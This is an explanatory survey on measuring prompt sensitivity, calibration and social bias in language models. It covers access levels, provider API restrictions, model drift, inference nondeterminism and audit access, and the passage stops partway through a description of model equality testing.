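# Measuring prompt sensitivity, calibration and bias in closed and open-weight language models

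## What is measured, and what each kind of access shows

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. It generates sentences by repeating this prediction, and further training enables it to answer questions. Researchers check whether its answers are right, and also study its prompt sensitivity, calibration and bias.

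Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change between prompts that ask the same thing. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France and then asking which city serves as France's capital. A model that answers only one of these correctly is sensitive to wording. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about eighty should be correct. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on text in which "he" follows "The professor said that" so often that the model links professors only with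 men.

Who runs a model determines how closely anyone can examine these properties. A closed model runs only on its provider's servers, and the provider keeps the weights (the numbers learned during training) private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, tokenizer and architecture, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

### From prompt to answer

One of the textbook's sample prompts comes from MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The prompt asks what the Python expression "a" + "ab" produces and offers (A) an error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. It ends with "Answer:", and the correct continuation is B.

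In a chat service, the operator puts a system prompt ahead of the user's question. This is a set of instructions about the assistant's role and tone that the user normally does not see. Jurafsky and Martin mention one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that runs to 1,700 words. The tokenizer then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached, and replaces each with an index number. Capital letters and spaces can change the tokens, so two prompts that look the same to a person may give the network different input. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports that two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Gemma 7B, were particularly sensitive to whitespace in the prompt during the development of one of its methods.

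Each index number selects an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token. The layers of the network then revise these lists. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the revision as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the model's internal state at one token position after layer $\ell$, represented as a list of numbers. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already there. After the last layer, the model normalises the final state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each of those tokens a score, called a logit.

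The softmax function turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1. Most services and programs also let the user set a temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Suppose those scores belonged to the letters B, C, A and D, and that no other token existed. The probabilities would be:

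| Temperature | B | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, though the order of the letters never changes. The log-odds between two answers, meaning the difference between their log-probabilities, make the effect easy to see. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

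$$\log p_B - \log p_C = \frac{u_B - u_C}{\tau}$$

The log-odds of B against C are 0.3 at temperature 1 and 0.6 at temperature 0.5, even though the network computed the same logits both times. A study that reports probabilities without the temperature therefore leaves out part of the result.

Finally, the program picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one, here B. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would print B in about 44 runs out of 100 and C in about 33. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

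### Where each kind of access stops

A researcher with output-only access sees only the text the model returns. With greedy decoding, that text is B on every run, whether B leads by 0.44 to 0.33 or by 0.99 to 0.01. Sampling at temperature 1 lets the researcher estimate the probabilities by counting answers, but a hundred runs still leave a standard error of about five percentage points on the share of B. Reducing that to half a point takes about ten thousand runs for each wording of each question. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* describes continuous sampling as ideal for models that hide their probabilities, but considers it too costly and uses a single sample.

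Log-probability access replaces the counting. The service returns the log-probability of each token it generated and perhaps of a few alternatives. One call would give about −0.8 for B and, if C is among the alternatives, about −1.1 for C. For longer answers, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

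With weight access the researcher runs the model and can read or change everything along the path.

| Stage | Output-only access | Log-probability access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text entering the network | Researcher's own part | Researcher's own part | All of it |
| Internal states | None | None | Every layer and position |
| Next-token probabilities | Only estimates from repeated runs | Generated tokens, perhaps a few alternatives | The whole vocabulary |
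| Returned text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row of the table matters because output-only measurements of a closed model are, strictly speaking, measurements of a service, which can include a system prompt and filters before and after the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an outsider cannot study those filters separately from the rest of the system. If one version of a question gets a refusal and its paraphrase gets an answer, the cause may be the model or a filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that such guardrails can also hide what the underlying model is able to do.

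Choosing an open-weight model does not guarantee fuller access. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 810 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics card holds. Many researchers therefore pay a hosting company to run such a model and see only what the host's interface returns. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) notes that many of these interfaces provide no token probabilities, which leaves researchers with output-only access. A host may also add its own system prompt or store the weights at reduced precision, and its customers may have no way to check. Conversely, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on a closed model's internals but cannot copy the weights. What providers expose changes over time, so researchers have to check it before each study.

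### Black, grey and white boxes

Most papers describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use these terms inconsistently. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, uses "black-box" for access to the output alone and says grey-box access may add the output's probability. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, reserve "black-box" for methods that work without log-probabilities. But Xin and colleagues apply "black-box / API-only" to a variant of their method that needs a probability for every answer option. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) uses "black-box" for a service that returned the log-probability of each output token from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, classify methods based on token probabilities as white-box, along with methods that need gradients or weights.

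Hayes and colleagues list semantic entropy as a black-box method, while Ou and colleagues list it as white-box. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Both labels are defensible, because the version Ou and colleagues describe weights each group by the likelihood of its answers, while a simpler version counts the answers and needs only their text.

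The meaning of "grey-box" varies most. Casper and colleagues use it for partial views of the internals, such as activations or sampling probabilities, and place fine-tuning (further training of the model) under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts fine-tuning as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, the term covers server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the model's internals. Checking what a published method takes as input is therefore a better way to tell whether it will run on a closed model than relying on its access label.

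### Training stages and reasoning traces

Two models with the same architecture can give very different probabilities because their developers trained them differently. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and often ignores instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a case in which an early GPT model, told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another instruction, to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

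Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or another model, and then on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training raises the probability of the preferred responses by design. After that, the probability of B reflects both what the training text made likely and what the trainers rewarded, and these two influences may affect calibration differently.

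Many recent models also generate a reasoning trace, a stretch of working that comes before the visible answer. The trace complicates the meaning of a token probability. If $x$ is the question and $r$ a possible trace, the overall probability that the model answers B is

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(B \mid x, r)$$

The log-probability of the final letter gives only the probability of that letter given the one reasoning trace that the run produced. If that trace concludes that the answer is B, the probability of B can be close to 1 even if half of all runs would conclude C. Closed providers hide or summarise the trace, so the researcher often cannot see the reasoning that the number depends on.

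### Three meanings of "bias"

In these studies, "bias" can mean social bias, among other things. For example, a researcher might show a model two job applications that are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's, and ask which applicant to hire. The model shows social bias if it picks the man more often regardless of which application comes first.

The model may instead favour whichever application comes first. That is response bias, a preference for an answer because of its position, label or wording. If the researcher always lists the man first, this bias will look like discrimination against women. Presenting every pair in both orders separates response bias from gender bias. In the Python question, the model would show response bias if it kept answering B after the researcher moved the correct option to D.

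Statistical bias is a property of the researcher's estimator, the formula that turns data into an estimate $\hat\theta$ of some true value $\theta$. It equals $E[\hat\theta] - \theta$, the gap between the estimator's average result over many repetitions of the study and the true value. Measures of prompt sensitivity are prone to this bias. Suppose a model answers B exactly half the time under each of two wordings, so its true sensitivity is zero. A researcher who draws 100 answers per wording and reports the absolute difference between the two shares of B answers will find, on average, a difference of about 5.6 percentage points. The shares differ by chance, and because an absolute difference can't be negative, these chance differences don't cancel out over repeated studies. With 10,000 answers per wording, the average difference would fall to about 0.6 points.

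### Ignorance and ambiguity

When a model gives B a probability of only 0.44, it may lack the knowledge to answer (epistemic uncertainty), or the question may have more than one good answer (aleatoric uncertainty). The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, also used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is a fair coin, where no amount of extra data supports a better prediction than 50% heads. In language models, aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from an ambiguous question. If someone asks who won the World Cup without naming the sport or the year, the probability should spread over several names. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that probability also spreads when one answer has several correct phrasings, so a model can have the fact right and still give each phrasing a modest probability.

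The difference matters for calibration because low confidence on an ambiguous question is not a fault in the model, but the two are hard to tell apart. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that carefully edited datasets contain few ambiguous questions. It concedes that some ambiguity may remain but treats it as negligible.

Ou and colleagues consider the whole division too crude for language models. They sort uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding. This scheme fits the path from prompt to text well. Prompt sensitivity is input uncertainty, since the wording varies while the weights stay fixed. The 33 runs in 100 that print C at temperature 1 come from decoding, and greedy decoding would remove them without changing the logits.

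The older terms are still common, but not every paper uses them in the standard way. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) calls a wrong answer "epistemic" if it was stated confidently and "aleatoric" if it was hedged. A wrong guess that came with an admission of missing information would therefore be "aleatoric", even though "epistemic" ordinarily refers to missing knowledge.

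## Checking what access you have and what it can support

By late 2026, the newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer offered some of the settings that researchers had used to study sensitivity and calibration. A method that worked on a 2025 model may therefore return an error on its successor, so choosing a method starts with reading the provider's current documentation and making a few test calls.

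### What the providers expose

Researchers usually reach a closed model through its API, which lets a program send prompts and settings and receive answers. Some settings control sampling, including temperature, top-k (which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens) and top-p (which limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p). Others turn reasoning off or request log-probabilities. Many APIs also used to let the user prefill the answer by writing its opening words, such as "The answer is", for the model to continue.

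The table is based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Anthropic's and Google's migration guides, as they stood in late 2026. For comparison, the last row covers an open-weight model run on the researcher's own hardware.

| Model | Reasoning off? | Custom temperature or top-p | Log-probabilities | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
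| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unsupported | Unsupported | Not covered |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Unsupported while reasoning is on | Unsupported while reasoning is on | Not covered |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes | Error | None offered | Error |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Error | None offered | Error |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Error | None offered | Error |
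| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No off setting listed | Ignored | Not returned | Error |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon | No, the lowest level is "low" | Users must remove it | Not covered | Users must remove it |
| Open-weight model run locally | Depends on the model | Any value | Whole vocabulary | Yes |

The entries for the smaller GPT-6 models need checking with a test call. OpenAI tells users to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability parameters whenever reasoning is on, which implies that they work with reasoning off, but OpenAI doesn't promise this. A developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error that OpenAI's API returned for the earlier GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." If OpenAI treats every GPT-6 model as a reasoning model, a log-probability request may fail even with reasoning off.

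Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and withdrew them from its 3.x models in little more than a year. Dong (2025) announced them for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* in July 2025. Later a user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two Gemini 3 models had started to fail overnight. Another user, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply on Google's forum was that the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities, and that this is intended.

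J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google is phasing that model out. In September 2026 Google (2026) restricted the 2.5 models on its Gemini API to people who had already used them, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 1 December notice that names Gemini 2.5 among the coming deprecations. Google's migration guide does not mention log-probabilities for Gemini 4, so researchers have to test whether it returns them.

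Silently ignoring a setting is worse than returning an error, because the researcher may never notice. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a request for temperature 0 and ignores it. OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many providers, does the same for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own API would return an error. At least one intermediary has also removed the request for log-probabilities from calls to xAI's Grok 4.20 and returned an ordinary-looking answer, although the model does return them when called directly.

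If a service ignores the temperature setting, a paper could report temperature 0 for runs that used the provider's default. One way to check is to ask the model for a random number between 1 and 100, a hundred times at temperature 0 and a hundred times at temperature 1. If the setting works, nearly all the answers at temperature 0 should match. If both batches are equally spread out, the service is ignoring the setting.

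Fixed settings also limit what you can learn from repeated sampling. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, users cannot change the defaults of temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. Suppose the model gives four possible answer tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The first two add up to 0.96, which is above the top-p threshold, so top-p sampling discards the other two. It then draws the first token about 94% of the time and the second about 6%. However many samples you draw, they will not show that the model gave the other two tokens any probability.

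### Designs that no longer run

The biggest loss is the standard way of scoring multiple-choice questions, which is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D. This gives the model's choice and its confidence in one call, but it is impossible on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Prefilling offered a partial substitute, since it could make the model answer with a letter before any explanation. Anthropic and Google now recommend structured outputs, which make the answer fit a format the user specifies but don't provide probabilities.

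Many studies use greedy decoding, setting the temperature to 0 so that any change in the answer would have to come from the prompt. Anthropic points out that this never guaranteed identical outputs, so losing the setting matters less than it seems. But without it, studies need more than one run per wording, because a model that answers B to one wording and C to its paraphrase might also have answered C on a second run of the original. Studies that vary the temperature to see how confidence responds can't use models without the setting at all.

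Researchers can still compare a model with and without reasoning on Claude Opus 5 and the smaller GPT-6 models. They can only compare more reasoning with less on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models. They also need to set the effort level themselves, since Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium. A study that compared the two at their defaults couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of effort.

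Opus 5.5 restricts two further designs. Its API checks whether anything before a stored reasoning trace has changed since the model produced it. A researcher studying social bias might want to change the name in the first message of a finished conversation and replay the rest, but this edit fails the check and may cause an error. The researcher has to run the whole conversation again for each name, and the later turns may then differ for reasons unrelated to the name. Anthropic also warns that the service may decline requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, which affects studies that ask a model to write out how it reached a decision.

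Researchers who can see only a model's text output can still paraphrase questions, ask for verbalised confidence, compare counterfactual pairs and sample answers repeatedly, but reasoning makes repeated sampling expensive. A study of 1,000 questions in ten wordings each, with 100 runs per wording and 500 output tokens per run, including reasoning, would produce 500 million output tokens. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, this would cost $10,000, or half that through Anthropic's slower batch service. The Gemini 4 models no longer return several candidate answers to one request, so each sample needs its own call.

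### Which research goals each kind of model supports

Even when a closed model accepts the settings a study needs, the results may not support the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to three problems.

A model's name may refer to different systems from one run to the next. In October 2026, for example, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could largely solve this problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that it has done so. They know of no provider that does all three.

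The credit assignment problem is that a researcher cannot tell whether a result comes from the model or from something the service adds, such as a system prompt, a filter, web search or a hidden decoding method. For example, Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside Opus 5.5, and users can have another model answer the requests that the classifiers decline. A study of prompt sensitivity may therefore compare two models by accident, because two wordings of the same question may go to different models.

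Anthropic labels such refusals in the response and gives the policy area concerned, so researchers can count them separately. This removes some of the uncertainty, but no such label shows whether there is a hidden system prompt or decoding method.

The information restriction problem is that generated text lacks information many tests need. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A good test of physical understanding checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's most likely continuation may be neither word, in which case its generated text does not answer the question. Researchers need probabilities for words they choose, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has supplied these probabilities since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21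 Labs.

Asking the model directly which word fits better would change the task. Earlier work cited in the paper found that, for grammar, such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. The large closed models would then look better than they should compared with open-weight ones.

The paper sorts research goals by whether a closed or an open-weight model is enough. The examples in this table apply the paper's categories to sensitivity, calibration and bias.

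| Research goal | Example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A service can give two applicants different advice because of their names | Enough | Enough |
| Generating a solution that someone can check | Rewriting a question so that human readers agree it means the same | Enough | Enough |
| Evaluation | How often a model changes its answer when the wording changes | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Enough |
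| Comparison | Whether one model is better calibrated than another | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Enough |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Whether post-training made a model overconfident | Only if all three problems are solved | Enough |
| Explaining behaviour from internals | Which internal states carry information about gender | Not enough | Sometimes, and may need training data or code |

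You cannot tell from the weights alone whether the test questions were in a model's training data. If they were, the model may look accurate and well calibrated on them but do worse on new ones. For questions like this, Michaelov and colleagues point to models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also publish the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

### The case for studying deployed systems

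Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as providers offer them now, are generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison or explanation. They advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible and reviewers to treat using a closed model without justification as grounds for rejection.

They allow exceptions. A study of how AI affects people should generally use the systems people use, and even one demonstration of a harmful behaviour can matter if the service is widely deployed. They also accept that a researcher could evaluate a closed service as a complete product if the versioning problem were solved, though the researcher would not learn why it behaves as it does.

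The framework's exception for harms is too narrow, because a single example rarely establishes social bias. If a service recommends a man over an equally qualified woman once, chance may explain it. To show bias, the researcher has to estimate how often each group gets the better outcome over many counterfactual pairs. That is an evaluation, which closed models can't yet support under the framework.

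Researchers can answer this objection by limiting their claims. Suppose a researcher finds that a hiring assistant preferred men in 56% of matched pairs during the first week of November 2026. The credit assignment problem does not threaten that finding, because applicants face the whole service, whether the model or its system prompt caused the gap. The versioning problem limits how long the figure stays informative, as with an opinion poll, but repeating the test later would show whether the gap persists. The objection is decisive only when the paper generalizes from "this service in that week" to "this model" or "language models".

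Results from an open-weight model would be more reproducible, but they would describe a system that was never used on the applicants. Using the open-weight model as a stand-in for the closed one would require separate evidence.

Most studies of deployed systems use the API, but most people use an app, which may have a different system prompt, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers often overlook this difference. A result from the API describes the products that developers build with the API, so a researcher who wants to make a claim about the app has to test the app.

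### How much access an audit needs

Auditors face the same choice with more at stake, since a regulator or a customer may rely on the result. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a system and reading its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model's internals and fine-tune the model to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results, to help auditors decide where to look.

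Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that every auditor should have at least query access. They favour this baseline because it balances trade secrets, data privacy, standardisation and efficiency. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test.

The two positions are compatible, since the least access an auditor should get may still be too little for a rigorous audit. With queries alone, an auditor can reject the hypothesis that a service treats two sets of names alike, because that hypothesis is about outputs. Showing that a system is unbiased is much harder. If an auditor runs 300 randomly chosen prompts and finds no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. A rare phrasing that triggers biased answers could lie outside that set. With the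 weights, an auditor can compute which changes to a prompt make a failure more likely and search for such phrasings directly.

Query access is often enough to show a problem with prompt sensitivity, calibration or bias, but rarely enough to rule one out. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about audits that certify a system as safe or fair. Cen and Alur's baseline of query access is still worth defending, because an auditor who can't query a system can't even test whether it treats two groups differently.

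### Routes between closed and open

Michaelov and colleagues note that some companies that host large open-weight models, including Hugging Face Inference, return log-probabilities and let users control generation. A host may still change the numerical precision, hardware or software while the weights keep the same name, so their suggestion that such hosts resolve the versioning problem goes too far. A researcher who rents a model should ask the host about all three and record the answers.

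Hosts that provide log-probabilities still don't give access to a model's internal states. Researchers can read the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service in the United States supported by the National Science Foundation, or the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF). With NDIF's software, NNsight, a researcher writes a short program that names the layers and token positions to read or change. The service runs the model on its own machines and returns the requested values. A group without large graphics cards can use it to train a probe, or to alter an internal state and see how the answer changes, but only on models the service hosts.

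No comparable public service exists for closed models. Google does offer fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026), so a researcher can test how further training changes the model's answers without seeing the weights or internal states.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask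 for delays.

These arrangements address part of Casper and colleagues' complaint, since outsiders can now see evidence that isn't available through any API. They do little to help researchers with other questions, because each company chooses who gets access. Readers also have to accept more without being able to check it. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

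## Keeping the model fixed during the study

Suppose a researcher runs one wording of 500 questions in the first week of a study and a second wording in the third week. If the provider updates the model in between, the answers will differ, and the difference will look like prompt sensitivity. Sending both wordings in random order over the same days largely prevents this, because any change then affects both alike. The same method works for the two halves of a counterfactual pair. It doesn't protect a calibration figure or a comparison with a model tested a month earlier, so the researcher also has to find out whether the model changed.

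### How a closed model changes under the same name

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can switch to a new model at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four releases or updates of "chat-latest" between 5 May and 6 August 2026. In June the name referred to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and in August to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Researchers should therefore request the most specific model name available.

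Even a specific model name doesn't guarantee that the service stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, but kept the same weights and name. In March, it fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, again without changing the name, and told users that some answers about images might improve.

System prompts can change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Faults in the provider's infrastructure can also change a model's responses. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and that at the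 peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A provider can also update its safety filters without changing the model, so one wording of a prompt may start to draw refusals halfway through a study. If declined requests can go to another model, researchers should keep that fallback off or record which model wrote each answer.

Finally, providers retire old versions, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can replicate work on a retired model. It is worth checking before the study starts that the announced retirement date leaves time to run a last round of tests and answer reviewers' questions.

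### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

The best-known case of drift involves models that are now long out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime. Confino (2023) reported the result for Fortune as a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2% in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*

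In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could score 100% on this test by calling every number prime. They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only their behaviour had changed. A model acquires its abilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes how it uses them.

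Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. They also added a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Told to think step by step? | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
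| Prime or composite | No | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Yes | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | No | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Most of the decline disappears when the prompt doesn't ask for steps, and on happy numbers the June version did slightly better. The June version no longer wrote out its working when asked to. On the prime test, the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's score with the step-by-step instruction rose instead, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

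Even the March version's 84% may overstate its ability to identify primes. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled that out would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with factors below 30, which may be why the same model appeared to be only guessing in their test.

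Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first prime test showed no loss of ability. But prompt sensitivity, calibration and bias are properties of behaviour, so a change in behaviour like this one would still ruin a study of them. A test for drift needs questions with different correct answers and should compare the text and length of the responses as well as the score.

### How often services change

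More recently, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies host for others. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. At that rate, a month-long study would have about a 7% chance of encountering a change if it used one endpoint, and about a 50% chance if it used ten.

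Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes. The host had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size.

The 2025 study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but these served older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Neither study shows how often the newest closed models change.

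### What can change around open weights

Downloading the weights lets researchers control the model version, but other things can still change the answers. Many people run quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits and so give slightly different logits. The chat template, which is the set of markers and role labels that a program puts around the user's message, may change with a software update. Some templates insert the current date, so the prompt changes every day.

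Hardware can also affect results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open-weight models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the number of requests processed together. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a maths contest with 30 questions, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero.

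Nine points on AIME is fewer than three questions, so the figure is large in large part because the test is small. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. That still matters in a study that reports that wording changes scores by two points.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, although in theory the text should be identical. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

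Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the logits for a prompt depend slightly on how busy the server is. The server processes users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the sums. A common explanation for the variation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order. That explanation is incomplete, because when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same each time.

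These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. Reasoning models are especially affected because they write thousands of tokens before they answer.

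Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with this software and 26 seconds without it.

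Researchers with their own hardware can accept that tradeoff, but users of a closed service have to rely on the provider. Setting a seed doesn't help, because a seed controls the random draw of tokens and has no effect on the arithmetic that depends on the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

A different answer at temperature 0 is not evidence that the model has changed. The researcher has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, and then test whether the new variation is larger.

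### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that needs only text. It works as follows:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts from the task of interest.
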